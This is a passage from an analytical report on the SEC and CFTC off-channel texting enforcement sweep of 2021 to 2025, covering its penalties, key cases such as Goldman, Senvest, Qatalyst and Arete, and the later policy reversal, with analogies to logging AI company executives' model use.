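Stricter rules also burdened other employees. Even telling a client "I'm running late" from a private phone would violate a new Bank of America policy, according to a memo that Business Insider obtained and Banking Dive summarised. One employee called the rules "over the top".

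The bank also had to examine how it tracked whether staff were using the new messaging tools. This is the most useful of the remedies against a supervisor who avoids the record, because unusually low use can be a warning sign. A busy trader whose approved phone shows almost no traffic is probably talking somewhere else. An AI company could make the same check on an executive who is known to rely on its models every day but whose usage log is nearly empty. The check would not recover the missing sessions, and an executive could defeat it by using the logged system for routine work and keeping only sensitive requests off it.

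## The settlements of 2022 to January 2025: sampling, penalties and consequences for individuals

The CFTC and the SEC both announced settlements with the same eleven banking and brokerage groups, including Bank of America, on 27 September 2022. Over the next two years the SEC also settled with regional banks, retail brokerages and insurers' investment arms. Its last round of settlements, in January 2025, included private equity managers such as Blackstone and KKR.

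The cases are similar enough to treat as one. The SEC opened its Barclays order with almost the same sentences it used for Goldman Sachs, and both describe a "widespread and longstanding failure" by staff, "including at senior levels". The repetition suggests that the practice was common, but also that the lawyers worked from a template, so the dozens of orders are not independent accounts of what happened.

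### How the SEC sampled senior staff's phones

Investigators found JPMorgan's missing messages because other people had copies. In September 2021 the SEC started looking for such messages directly, through what it called a "risk-based initiative" to check whether broker-dealers were keeping business messages from personal devices. Firms gathered messages from the phones of a sample of their staff. According to the SEC (2022), the samples at the first group of firms included senior and junior investment bankers and debt and equity traders.

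The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC* (2022) has the clearest results for senior people. SEC staff asked for data on about 30 senior employees, and all of them had used unapproved channels for business to at least some extent. Between January 2018 and September 2021 they sent and received tens of thousands of such messages. One managing director with a global role in the investment bank exchanged thousands with colleagues, clients and people at other firms. The head of a trading desk texted with more than 90 business contacts.

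The SEC sampled about 30 people at Bank of America's broker-dealer and found that nearly all of them had used unapproved channels, according to American Banker's *The WhatsApp record-keeping violations that brought banks $1.8B in fines*. The *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, from August 2023, reports that the CFTC's orders also repeatedly found that most sampled employees had used such channels.

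The samples helped the SEC show that off-channel messaging was widespread and that supervisors were not enforcing the policy, though it did not need a sample to prove a recordkeeping breach. The SEC based its supervision charge against LPL, a large retail brokerage, on the lack of a system that could reasonably be expected to show whether staff were following the rules.

Thirty people can be enough to support such a conclusion. Suppose the SEC had drawn Goldman's thirty at random from all the firm's senior staff. If only 90 percent of senior staff had texted about business, the chance that all thirty had done so would be about 4 percent. The true share would therefore very probably be above 90 percent.

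The SEC did not explain in the order how it chose the thirty, however. If it asked for the people with the most client contact, or for names that had come up in other investigations, the result would overstate how common the practice was among senior staff. The SEC also counted someone who sent a handful of business texts the same as someone who sent thousands.

Johnson called the violations that investigators had found "the proverbial tip of the iceberg". She was surely right that there were many more messages, since nobody had searched most employees' phones, but a sample like Goldman's cannot show what share of the workforce was texting. It does give some evidence about leaders, the group that matters most for a rule about AI executives.

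The sweep produced weaker evidence of harm than the JPMorgan case had. At JPMorgan, investigators had found specific texts that the bank should have handed over but had not. In Goldman's case, the SEC wrote only that the firm had "likely deprived" it of messages in various investigations, because Goldman had answered subpoenas during the years when its staff were texting.

Sampling worked because the phones still held messages that the firms had not archived. An AI executive's unlogged sessions with a frontier model might leave no record on any device to sample.

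### The waves and the totals

The agencies announced most of the cases in batches, often on the same day.

| Date | Firms the SEC charged | SEC penalties | Related CFTC settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2021 | J.P. Morgan Securities | $125 million | $75 million |
| 27 September 2022 | 16 | $1.1 billion | $710 million |
| 8 August 2023 | 11 | $289 million | $260 million (four banks) |
| 29 September 2023 | 10 | $79 million | Interactive Brokers |
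| 9 February 2024 | 16 | $81 million | $7 million, in March 2024 |
| 3 April 2024 | Senvest Management | $6.5 million | – |
| 14 August 2024 | 26 | $393 million | Toronto-Dominion, Cowen, Truist |
| 24 September 2024 | 12 | $88 million | Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce |
| 13 January 2025 | 12 | $63 million | – |

The SEC counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). That fiscal year began in October 2021, so the count includes JPMorgan. The SEC penalties in the table total a little over $2.2 billion, and smaller cases that the agency settled separately presumably make up the rest.

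The CFTC (2024) reported a total of $1.124 billion from 22 institutions as of March 2024, before its last few settlements, so the two agencies together collected more than $3.4 billion.

Press reports sometimes confuse the SEC's total with the combined total for the SEC and CFTC. In August 2024, ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams LPL, Raymond James & 24 Other Firms* (2024) attributed more than $3 billion in fines to the SEC alone. The SEC's penalties then totaled about $2.1 billion, and the higher figure is roughly right only if it includes the CFTC's.

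Accounts of the CFTC's share of the August 2023 penalties also differ. Compliance Chief 360's *SEC, CFTC Order Firms to Pay $555M in Penalties for Recordkeeping Failures* gives $260 million, while Johnson gave $266 million, the only figure that fits the $555 million total. The $6 million gap is probably the CFTC's fine on Wedbush, a smaller broker that settled the same day as the four banks.

### What decided the size of a fine

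The SEC did not publish a formula for these penalties, but the amounts suggest that it sorted firms into bands by size. Eight of the banks that settled in September 2022 each paid the SEC $125 million, the same as JPMorgan the year before, although their staff are unlikely to have broken the rule to exactly the same extent. Jefferies and Nomura each paid $50 million, and Cantor Fitzgerald paid $10 million. In August 2024 four large retail brokerages (Ameriprise, Edward Jones, LPL and Raymond James) each paid $50 million.

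Within a band, a bank seems to have gained little by policing its staff better than its rivals did. Morgan Stanley had dismissed senior commodities employees over messaging in 2020. According to American Banker, the SEC noted in its order that the bank had disciplined others too, but the fine was still $125 million. Deutsche Bank had clearly warned its employees about unauthorised apps, trained them and invested in new technology, but paid the same amount.

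Reporting a violation before the SEC found it made a much bigger difference. The SEC (2023) fined Perella Weinberg, an investment bank that had reported itself, $2.5 million in September 2023. The five other groups that settled that day each paid at least $8 million. The fairest comparison is between two regional banks of similar size in the SEC's *Sixteen Firms to Pay More Than $81 Million Combined to Settle Charges* (2024). Huntington's brokerage businesses reported themselves and paid $1.25 million, while KeyBank's did not and paid $10 million.

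These differences give a rough idea of when it was worth self-reporting. If a firm that reports itself pays Huntington's fine and a firm the SEC catches first pays KeyBank's, reporting is cheaper whenever the firm thinks its chance of being caught is above one in eight. The calculation leaves out legal fees and assumes that the regulator will keep looking. A firm that expects the sweep to end has much less reason to report itself.

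Size still affected penalties among smaller firms. Haitong International's US brokerage paid $400,000 without any credit for self-reporting, according to the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024). Truist, which reported itself, paid $5.5 million in the same wave.

White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* reports that firms that self-reported still had to admit the same violations as other firms, hire compliance consultants and pay significant penalties. Qatalyst, however, paid no penalty.

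Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, explained the September 2024 settlements in the SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) and named other factors that could raise a fine. He singled out widespread and longstanding failures, especially those that might have compromised a firm's answers to SEC subpoenas.

None of this fully explains the January 2025 fines. According to the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025), Blackstone's advisory businesses paid $12 million, the most of any firm in that wave. Less than four months earlier, Stifel, a much smaller company, had paid $35 million. Advisers have a narrower recordkeeping duty than broker-dealers, which may account for part of the difference.

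The fines were small relative to the largest banks' earnings. Goldman Sachs paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC, and reported net earnings of about $11.3 billion for 2022. Together, the two fines were less than 2 percent of those earnings, or about a week's profit, for texting that went on for nearly four years. Fines of this size would matter even less to a frontier developer worth more than a trillion dollars, unless the rule tied them to revenue.

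Some of the settlements' other terms may have mattered more to the firms. The Goldman order let the bank oversee its own compliance consultant, whereas JPMorgan's consultant had worked under the board's audit committee. But Goldman could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's written approval. If the two could not settle a disagreement about a recommendation within 60 days, the consultant's decision was final. The consultant also had to agree not to take other work from Goldman during the engagement or for two years afterwards, which removed one reason to go easy on the bank.

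A settlement could also threaten a firm's right to do business, which for a broker is a far more serious threat than a $50 million fine. LPL had to apply to FINRA to keep its membership after the SEC's order against it, according to FINRA (2025). The order would also have barred LPL from using several exemptions that make it easier to sell securities without full registration, but the SEC waived those bars the same day.

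### Senvest: senior officers whose phones deleted their messages

On 3 April 2024 the SEC settled with Senvest Management, a New York investment fund adviser. *In the Matter of Senvest Management, LLC* (2024) found that staff had exchanged thousands of business messages on personal devices between January 2019 and December 2021. At least three senior officers had set their phones to delete messages automatically after 30 days. Senvest admitted these facts.

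Because of the deletions, neither the firm nor the SEC could establish how many messages there had been or what they were about. Investigators found copies on other people's devices showing that some of the lost messages concerned business, including some that the law required the firm to keep.

The SEC did not find that the Senvest officers had chosen automatic deletion to hide anything, and it did not have to settle what they intended. The setting is an ordinary option on many phones, and someone might turn it on to save space or for privacy. The Bank of America desk head's purpose is easier to guess, because he had asked people to delete messages.

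Unlike many firms, Senvest had policies that allowed it to check employees' personal devices for business messages, but it never did so during the three years the SEC examined. Staff could use other channels in an emergency if they reported it and copied the messages to their work email, but nobody who texted off-channel copied the messages. Every year all employees confirmed in writing that they had read and followed the manual containing these rules.

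The order gives no reason why the firm never looked at the phones. Inspecting them would have meant asking the firm's most senior people to hand over theirs, which is awkward for a subordinate. After the investigation, Senvest gave employees company phones that automatically copy messages into its archive, so keeping a record no longer depended on asking people for their phones.

The case is sometimes useful as a simple example of executives deleting records, but Senvest also failed to enforce its code of ethics. Some employees had traded in their personal accounts without the required approval, including a managing director who traded a security that a Senvest fund owned. The SEC (2024) announced a single $6.5 million penalty for all the violations, so nobody outside the agency can say how much of it was for the messages. The SEC did not name or charge the three officers.

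An AI company could easily repeat Senvest's mistake. If executives can choose how long the company keeps logs of their own sessions with a model, some will choose a short period for innocent reasons, and the company will lose those records just as it would if the executives had something to hide. Someone other than the executive should set the retention period, and whoever can inspect the logs should do so on a fixed schedule.

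### What happened to the people who sent the messages

The SEC described all 95 of its actions as cases against firms, and the CFTC's total includes only financial institutions, so neither agency charged a senior manager for off-channel messaging alone in those cases. John Patrick Gorman, the swaps trader who deleted his texts, faced charges of manipulation and false statements.

In the Goldman order, as in JPMorgan's, the SEC treated employees who texted as having aided and abetted the firm's violation. It had evidence from some of these employees' own phones, but did not explain why it took no action against them.

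One likely reason is that cases against individuals are more expensive to bring. A bank will often settle to end a matter, but a managing director whose career is at stake has more reason to fight, and the SEC would have had to prove what each person knew. It is also hard to justify punishing only a few people when nearly everyone in a sample has broken the rule.

FINRA had gone further and brought cases over unapproved messaging that ended in suspensions, according to *What's Up With WhatsApp and Text Messaging?* by the law firm Carlton Fields.

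Employers imposed most of the punishment on individuals. In January 2023 Morgan Stanley was imposing penalties that ranged from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million per person, according to *Morgan Stanley hits bankers with $1m penalties for messaging breaches* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The bank used a points system based on how many messages someone had sent, their seniority and whether they had already received a warning. It took the money out of past bonuses or future pay. The report relied on people briefed on the matter, and Morgan Stanley declined to comment.

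Reuters confirmed the main points with two sources of its own. *Morgan Stanley penalizes employees as much as $1 million for WhatsApp breaches* (Nguyen and Azhar, 2023) added that some other banks had told staff they would cut the pay of anyone they caught using unauthorised channels. Credit Suisse and HSBC had also dismissed bankers, according to the Financial Times.

A banker penalized $1 million for texting paid more than ten times what the CFTC later collected from Gorman, who had deleted messages that investigators had asked him to keep. Employers can act faster than regulators and don't have to prove their case in court. They can also base penalties on pay, which is probably why Morgan Stanley's penalties could hurt a senior banker more than a government fine would.

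However, outsiders can't check how fairly a bank applied its system. For two years, Goldman had to report each case of discipline over messaging to the SEC, but the public does not see those reports. Nobody outside Morgan Stanley knows how many people lost money or whether any of its top executives were among them.

Internal discipline also requires someone senior enough to impose it. A bank's management can cut a managing director's bonus, but only the board can cut the chief executive's. A points system like Morgan Stanley's would therefore discipline an AI company's leaders only if independent directors ran it and received the evidence directly.

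### Whether people stopped texting

Fining one firm did not quickly change behaviour at others. In March 2024, more than two years after the JPMorgan settlement, the CFTC fined U.S. Bank and Oppenheimer a combined $7 million. It found that both had failed to stop staff, including senior employees, from using unapproved channels "from at least 2019 to the present". Qatalyst's violations also continued after the first cases in 2021, although the firm had made substantial efforts to comply.

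Johnson seems to have had doubts as well. In August 2023 she repeated, almost word for word, her September 2022 call for additional policies to deter such conduct.

Self-reporting offers some evidence that the fines had an effect. In the SEC's five waves from September 2023 to January 2025, nine of the 50 firms or corporate groups that settled had reported themselves. Qatalyst did so after an internal investigation prompted by the earlier cases. Grewal said in the SEC (2023) announcement of the August 2023 settlements that some firms had heeded the agency's message but many still had not. However, self-reporting shows only that a firm has looked for past violations, not that its staff have stopped committing them.

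Firms also changed their systems. Deutsche Bank said it had introduced approved text and chat platforms. Morgan Stanley began training staff to move even messages about the time or place of a meeting to an official channel, on the theory that trivial exchanges often lead to important ones. Many banks told employees to photograph work messages on their personal devices and forward them to compliance. Like the yearly attestations, this last measure depends on employees' honesty.

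People do not always use better tools when they have them. Deutsche Bank already had an approved and monitored version of WhatsApp during the period the SEC investigated, but some employees still used unapproved WhatsApp accounts, perhaps for the same reasons of convenience and candour as at JPMorgan.

Vendor surveys are a poor guide to whether behaviour has improved. Companies such as Smarsh and Global Relay sell software that archives messages, so they gain when firms believe that the problem is serious and that technology can solve it. Global Relay also publishes GRIP, the compliance news site that reported on the Gorman settlement. Law firms and compliance consultants also benefit when clients are worried.

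The consultants' files probably hold the best evidence of whether senior staff were still texting after the fines. Goldman's consultant had to assess the bank's progress a year after the first report, and the bank's internal auditors had to carry out a separate check. Comparing those findings across firms would show whether the texting had continued. The order keeps the consultant's reports confidential, on the ground that publishing them could discourage cooperation, but it lets the SEC disclose them if it decides this would further its duties. A rule for AI companies could avoid this confidentiality problem by requiring a public summary of each follow-up review.

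## Qatalyst, 2024, and the SEC's change of course

Qatalyst Partners, a San Francisco investment bank, reported itself to the SEC in March 2024 after finding that several of its staff had texted about its business on their own phones. Its settlement that September carried no fine, but it gave critics of the SEC's campaign their best example. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two Republican commissioners, argued that a firm could do nearly everything right and still break the recordkeeping rule. The campaign ended within four months, by which time Donald Trump had returned to the presidency and Uyeda had become the SEC's acting chairman.

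### What Qatalyst had done to comply

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024), the firm registered as a broker-dealer in 2008 and that year began telling staff not to use personal email, chat or texts for business. It also told them to leave their personal numbers out of their email signatures. From 2015 it required anyone who received a business message on an unapproved app to forward it promptly. In 2017 it introduced a texting service that kept copies, and in 2020 it required everyone to have a work phone that archived exchanges with business contacts and let staff keep their personal contacts separate. Between 2012 and 2023 the firm disciplined at least 17 people, at all levels of seniority, for breaking these rules.

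A small number of people at Qatalyst, including senior leaders, still texted about business from at least 2021. The SEC found that the firm had broken the recordkeeping rule and failed to supervise its staff. It censured Qatalyst, ordered it not to break the rule again, and required it to admit the facts. The SEC did not require the firm to hire an outside consultant, but it reserved the right to seek a penalty later if Qatalyst had knowingly given it false information.

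The SEC credited the firm's earlier efforts and its self-report. It also found that staff had largely followed the forwarding rule, which suggests that the firm held copies of many of the messages.

### Whether a firm can be liable without being at fault

The dispute centered on the word "always" in the SEC's order, which faulted Qatalyst for not monitoring staff closely enough to ensure that they were always following its policies. Peirce and Uyeda replied that this "equates reasonableness with perfection", in a dissent that Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps* quotes at length. They argued that because people are imperfect, even a firm that tried as hard as Qatalyst would face enforcement "time and again". They concluded that firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance".

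The objection is weak against the recordkeeping charge, because effort is no defence to it. Qatalyst had not kept all its business messages, and its efforts could affect only the penalty.

A firm accused of failure to supervise, by contrast, has a defence if it had a reasonable system for catching violations, but a standard of "always" almost eliminates that defence. The SEC could have made a better argument by telling Qatalyst to spot-check a few personal phones each year. Compliance staff reviewed random samples of messages on approved platforms, but for personal phones the firm relied on staff to forward messages and sign a yearly attestation. As Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) points out, the order did not explain what more the firm could have done. Spot checks would also have run into the privacy concerns that Peirce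 and Uyeda raised.

Liability without fault can still encourage firms to take care if doing so reduces the penalty. Qatalyst paid nothing, which fits that idea. But Deutsche Bank's efforts had not lowered its fine, so firms had little reason to expect credit unless they also reported their own violations. Morgan Lewis, which advises such firms, warned that self-reporting would almost certainly lead to an investigation and a public order.

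An AI developer would find it easier than Qatalyst to meet a strict standard, because its models run on its own computers. If a session is missing from the log, somebody has usually built or permitted a way around the log. An executive who uses a rival's model on a private laptop is in the same position as the Qatalyst employees who texted off-channel, and a fair rule would require the developer to make only reasonable efforts to prevent that.

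### The critics' wider case

Critics objected first to the cost. The SEC alone collected $2.3 billion, and most firms also had to pay a consultant for several years. In August 2024, a month before the Qatalyst case, Uyeda called the penalties "astonishing" because no investor had been harmed, according to Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines*.

Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April 2025, made the same point about the agency's own resources in an October 2025 speech that Mondo Visione published. He said some past recordkeeping cases had used resources out of proportion to any measure of investor harm. He wanted the SEC to treat "benign or innocent actions" differently from cases of real harm.

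The SEC officially adopted this view in its fiscal 2025 enforcement results, published in April 2026. According to the text on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the 95 off-channel cases, together with 13 cases about crypto firms and the definition of a dealer, "identified no direct investor harm" and did not benefit investors. The agency also called all 108 cases a misreading of the securities laws.

That last accusation is hard to accept for the off-channel cases. Rule 17a-4 covers "all communications" about a broker-dealer's business, and in February 2026 a federal judge let the SEC pursue a similar charge against Arete Wealth Management, a brokerage. The SEC's current leadership kept that charge when the agency amended its complaint in April 2025.

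Atkins's complaint about resources is more plausible, though nobody outside the agency can measure how many resources the cases used. Each case was probably easy to bring, because almost every firm settled and the SEC reused much of the same text. But staff still had to review messages from many phones in each one, and they might otherwise have worked on fraud.

Another complaint is that the rules are out of date. In January 2026 Peirce told people who work in the municipal bond market about the trouble caused by rules from "an era of ink and paper", and gave the off-channel cases as her example, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Hoping for Change* (2026). She was right that the test for which messages count as records is outdated. The SEC could have revisited it in 2022, when it modernised its storage requirements in the middle of the sweep.

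Radical Compliance suggested that the SEC relied on enforcement instead of writing new rules because enforcement was safer. Two Supreme Court decisions in 2024 had made agency rules easier to challenge, and most companies would rather settle than fight. That may explain why the SEC did not change course in 2024, but the decisions cannot explain its original choice, because the sweep began three years before them.

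The complaint about everyday chat is the most fundamental because it concerns the purpose of keeping records. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) describes industry observers' view that the SEC had turned every hallway conversation into a record. Broker-dealers don't have to record most conversations, but they must keep a text about the same subject. Peirce and Uyeda asked whether the SEC should exempt the "modern-day equivalent of oral chatter".

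Such an exemption would be hard to draft. At Bank of America, traders used a Signal chat to ask their boss to approve trades, and at JPMorgan the messages covered investment strategy as well as meetings. If the exemption depended on how casual a message was, the sender would decide which messages to keep, and people with something to hide would write casually. An exemption for logistics, such as a text saying someone is running late, would be safer because an examiner could tell from the text whether it qualified, but only if the firm had kept the message.

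### Whether the lost messages hid any harm

Defenders of the fines reply that missing records would hide any harm to clients, so the fact that nobody has found a cheated client is weak evidence that none were cheated.

The admissions by JPMorgan and Bank of America about missing evidence give this argument some support. The case of Atom Investors, an investment adviser that settled with the SEC the day before Qatalyst did, does too. According to Morgan Lewis, Atom received a subpoena in 2021 in an investigation of someone else and found that it had not kept some of the messages the SEC wanted, including messages from senior managers about investment recommendations and orders to buy or sell securities.

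The evidence is weaker in other cases, including Goldman's. In the Qatalyst order, the SEC did not mention any investigation that the texts had slowed.

Private texts in other cases were sometimes about serious matters. The swaps trader John Patrick Gorman's texts were part of a manipulation case, though the CFTC later dropped that charge. The SEC alleged that brokers at Arete used texts to hide that they were selling investors shares in an oil and gas venture that turned out to be a fraud. When investigators find harm in private texts, they usually bring a fraud or manipulation case, and the missing records become a side issue. Cases that concern only recordkeeping will therefore include few with proven victims, however harmful private texting is overall. The SEC's statement that its 95 cases identified no direct harm appears accurate, but it is weak evidence that the practice was harmless.

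The argument from lost evidence justifies a duty to keep records, but it applies equally to every missing message, so it cannot establish whether a firm should pay $1 million or $100 million. The SEC could have fined firms more when the missing messages fell under a subpoena and less when nobody had asked for them, but it did not do so consistently. Atom paid nothing, and Goldman paid $125 million. Atom had reported itself and Goldman is far larger, but the gap still shows that the proven loss of evidence had little effect on the size of the penalty.

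The critics are therefore right that the SEC never tied its largest fines to a comparable injury, but they go too far when they treat the violations as harmless. An agency that enforced a similar duty on AI companies would face the same criticism within a few years. It could prepare by publishing an annual count of the investigations that missing logs had delayed or stopped. The SEC published no such count, and by 2026 its new leaders were describing its campaign as a hunt for headlines.

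### What the agencies did after January 2025

According to Choe and Patrone, the SEC announced its last group of settlements a week before Trump took office and had brought no similar case by March 2026. That month, Uyeda told investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritize stand-alone off-channel cases. He said enforcement was aimed at people who cause harm or are very likely to, Nicodemus (2026) reported for Compliance Week. The SEC can still add a recordkeeping charge to a fraud case.

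Peirce told a SIFMA seminar in 2026 that the enforcement division was "open for business" but signalled a different approach, pointing to the off-channel cases, according to Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry*. Although she wants looser rules on messages, she also said that firms remain responsible for what their AI agents do.

In results announced on 10 November, the SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for fiscal 2026, down from 456 the year before, and $343 million in civil penalties. It had collected more than that from off-channel settlements on a single day in August 2024. Two-thirds of its stand-alone cases in fiscal 2026 included charges against an individual. One of the main criticisms of the off-channel sweep was that the SEC had not charged any senior manager solely for texting. Its new interest in individuals might have answered that criticism if it had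 still been bringing such cases.

The CFTC's position is less clear. In her September 2024 *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Action*, Pham (2024) objected to a settlement with a unit of the broker Piper Sandler, writing that the agency had no evidence of a breach of its own recordkeeping rules and was piggybacking on an SEC investigation into securities business. She became the CFTC's acting chair in January 2025. Since then the agency has promised a more lenient policy but has still settled with Gorman over his false statements, so it may now be punishing people who lie to investigators but not firms that merely lose texts.

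FINRA has continued to fine firms for off-channel messaging. In January 2026 it fined the brokerage Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000, as Choe and Patrone note. A firm that ignored its messages in 2026 still ran some risk of a fine, but a much smaller one than the larger retail brokerages had paid the SEC.

### Why the earlier settlements stood

Firms that had settled before January 2025 expected the SEC's new leadership to be as lenient as its statements suggested. Sixteen of them, including Ameriprise, LPL and Raymond James, asked for the milder terms that the last group to settle had received. They wanted a one-time audit instead of a two-year consultancy, an end to the requirement to report staff discipline, and relief from extra FINRA supervision, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Bid to Modify 16 Firms' Texting Fine Orders* (2025).

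The supervision was a side effect of the settlements. FINRA explains that the way the SEC had structured them disqualified each broker-dealer from FINRA membership. Like LPL, each firm had to apply to remain a member, and it also had to accept a plan of closer supervision. Comparable SEC settlements had typically led to fewer than five applications a year, but the sweep produced 77.

In April 2025 the SEC refused the firms' request by two votes to one. The majority wrote that reopening a settlement requires compelling or extraordinary circumstances, and that "settlor's remorse" was not enough. Peirce dissented. The commission had only three members at the time, so Uyeda, who had joined her in the Qatalyst dissent, must have voted to hold the firms to their terms. Peirce agreed that the firms had not met the usual legal test, but she would have made the extra steps voluntary because the SEC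 had never explained why firms that committed the same violation received such different terms.

That June the SEC turned down a request covering five more orders, according to NYU SEED's database entry *Tudor, Pickering, Holt & Co. Securities LLC*. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Requests to Modify More Texting Settlements* (2025) reports that one of the firms was Kroll Bond Rating Agency, whose senior executives and heads of rating groups had texted about credit ratings.

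FINRA then said it would narrow the supervision plans so that firms mainly had to complete the steps they had promised the SEC and send FINRA proof. Its rules did not allow it to cancel the plans, but it thought firms with similar violations should have similar obligations.

Apex Clearing, a broker-dealer that had settled in August 2024, challenged the refusal in court, arguing that the SEC had to treat like cases alike. The Fifth Circuit ruled against Apex on 25 August 2026 in *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The judges would not consider the SEC's argument that Apex had given up its right to go to court, because the agency had not raised it earlier.

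The judges then found that the SEC had treated Apex's motion as it treated other requests to reopen a settlement. In the precedent Apex relied on, the enforcement division had not opposed the change, and the terms were becoming unworkable and had no end date. None of that was true for Apex. The judges accepted that the January 2025 firms had received lighter terms and called those firms lucky. But Apex, they wrote, had "consented to the hammering", and an agency may settle with different parties on different terms.

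The decision concerns the finality of settlements, and the judges did not rule on whether the off-channel cases were sound. It is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent. Still, an agency whose leaders had publicly condemned the sweep went to court to defend its results. The SEC's enforcement division had warned that reopening these orders would invite other firms to reopen all kinds of settlements. The promises made in these settlements outlasted the policy that produced them, so binding commitments by individual AI companies have some value even if a later government loses interest in the subject.

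### Proposals to change the rule

A rule change would protect firms better than an enforcement policy, which a later commission can reverse without notice. SIFMA and its asset management group have asked the SEC to modernise its communications and recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers, advisers and dealers in security-based swaps. Choe and Patrone wrote that, as of March 2026, the agency had not indicated that it would formally take up the request, though its officials had invited firms to talk with them.

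By July the SEC had put two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), one was meant to clarify or remove the "business as such" test for broker-dealers. The compliance consultant Amy Lynch linked that proposal to lessons from the off-channel cases. Agencies often miss their agenda dates, and a proposal changes nothing until the SEC has taken public comments and voted on a final version.

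The SEC could replace the phrase with the closed list it uses for advisers. Most small talk would then fall outside the rule, but so would many messages among executives about how to run the firm, such as whether to close a trading desk or how to respond to a regulator. Because the list is built around clients and trades, it would capture top executives' messages least. Anyone who adapted the list for AI companies would have to add the decisions that only leaders make, such as when to release a model or whether to override a safety objection.

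### A duty that depends on who enforces it

The wording of Rule 17a-4(b)(4) did not change between the SEC's last sweep settlement in January 2025 and its July 2026 agenda. A firm that lost its managers' texts would have broken the same rule on either date, but by July 2026 it had little reason to expect the SEC to act unless there was also fraud. During the sweep, a one-in-eight chance of being caught had made self-reporting worthwhile, but by 2026 few firms could have put their chance that high.

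Some deterrence remains because federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties, so a commission appointed after the 2028 presidential election could still pursue a firm for messages it lost in 2026. Cautious firms will probably keep archiving for that reason, and because they have already bought the software, but firms that archived only to avoid a fine have less reason to continue.

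The parts of the sweep that lasted were mostly those that no longer needed the SEC's attention. A company phone that archives every message keeps doing so whoever chairs the agency, but inspections of private phones happen only if someone orders them. A rule for AI executives would hold up better if it required automatic logging and a copy held by an outside party from the start, because a company would have to take a visible step to undo them. It would also help if a second body could enforce the rule, as FINRA can for brokerage firms. If Congress wrote the core duty into law, new commissioners could neglect it but could not narrow it by themselves.

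## What counts as a business record: text messages in the Arete case, and AI prompts

The SEC's recordkeeping rule for broker-dealers has included the phrase "business as such" since 1961, but the SEC has never defined it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. Because nearly every firm accused of losing texts settled, no judge had to define it either. Arete Wealth Management, a brokerage, asked a court to dismiss the SEC's charge, arguing that the phrase was too vague to enforce. A federal judge in the Northern District of Illinois refused on 27 February 2026.

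The Arete ruling helps clarify when text messages count as business records, but it helps less with what bank staff type into AI tools. There, firms disagree about the word "communications", which appears earlier in the same rule. Banks' duty to keep records is the closest current law comes to requiring a record of how people use AI, but it is unclear whether that duty covers prompts at all.

### What Arete argued and what the judge decided

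The SEC sued on 17 January 2025, four days after announcing its last group of off-channel settlements. The defendants included Arete, an affiliated investment adviser, several of Arete's former representatives and its former chief compliance officer. The representatives had recommended shares in Zona Energy, an oil and gas venture that turned out to be a fraud. The SEC accused them of selling the shares outside the firm's business and not telling investors what they earned from the sales. The SEC (2025) alleged in its complaint that the investors lost nearly all the money they put in.

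The brokerage faced only the recordkeeping charge. The SEC said the representatives had used text messages to hide that they were approaching investors, and that the brokerage had not kept the texts.

Arete argued that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague. The Constitution requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and Arete said the SEC had offered "no meaningful guidance" on a phrase that no court had interpreted. It complained that the agency had instead used settlements, which bound only the firms that signed them, to extend the rule to texts. It also cited criticism of the sweep by Atkins, Peirce and Uyeda.

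Choe and Patrone recount that the judge was unpersuaded, finding it "difficult to imagine" that "as such" could refer to anything "except broker-dealer matters". The judge reproduced one text exchange in the opinion and concluded that the messages dealt with customer solicitations, investments, approvals and fundraising. Arete had also argued that an industry-wide problem suggests unclear standards more than misconduct. The judge replied that misconduct is not excused "simply because it recurs". The judge also noted that the two commissioners who dissented in the Qatalyst case had called for new rules, and that until the rules change, "the rules say what they say".

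This settles the easy cases. Someone who challenges a law as vague usually has to show that it is vague about their own conduct, and Arete's representatives had texted about selling securities to customers, which is a brokerage's core work. The words "as such" seem to limit the duty to what a firm does as a broker-dealer, so a text about the office lease probably falls outside it. A chief executive's text about closing a bond desk is harder to classify, since it concerns both the securities business and the running of a company. The judge had no reason to decide whether the duty covers such messages, though they are the ones senior people are most likely to send.

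The decision also has limited legal force. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so the SEC still had to prove them. A district court's reading does not bind other judges. The suit was still pending according to an update by White Securities Law, a firm that represents investors. There appears to be no later ruling on the phrase.

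The case may also end without a final ruling. The SEC has sometimes abandoned lawsuits after winning the early arguments, as it did in February 2025 with its case against Coinbase, a crypto exchange. But it has so far kept the recordkeeping charge against Arete.

### When an employee is liable for texting

The recordkeeping duty falls on the firm, so the SEC can hold an employee liable only for helping the firm break it. Under the Exchange Act, that help must be substantial and given knowingly or recklessly. The SEC had relied on this theory in its settlements with JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs without charging any employee. In Arete it did bring the charge, and the judge let it proceed.

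Arete had banned texting about business, and the representatives knew this but allegedly texted anyway to avoid the firm's review. The judge inferred from these facts that they knew the firm would not keep the messages, which was enough at this stage. Written bans did little to stop texting at the large banks, but under the Arete ruling they are also evidence of what employees who had read them knew.

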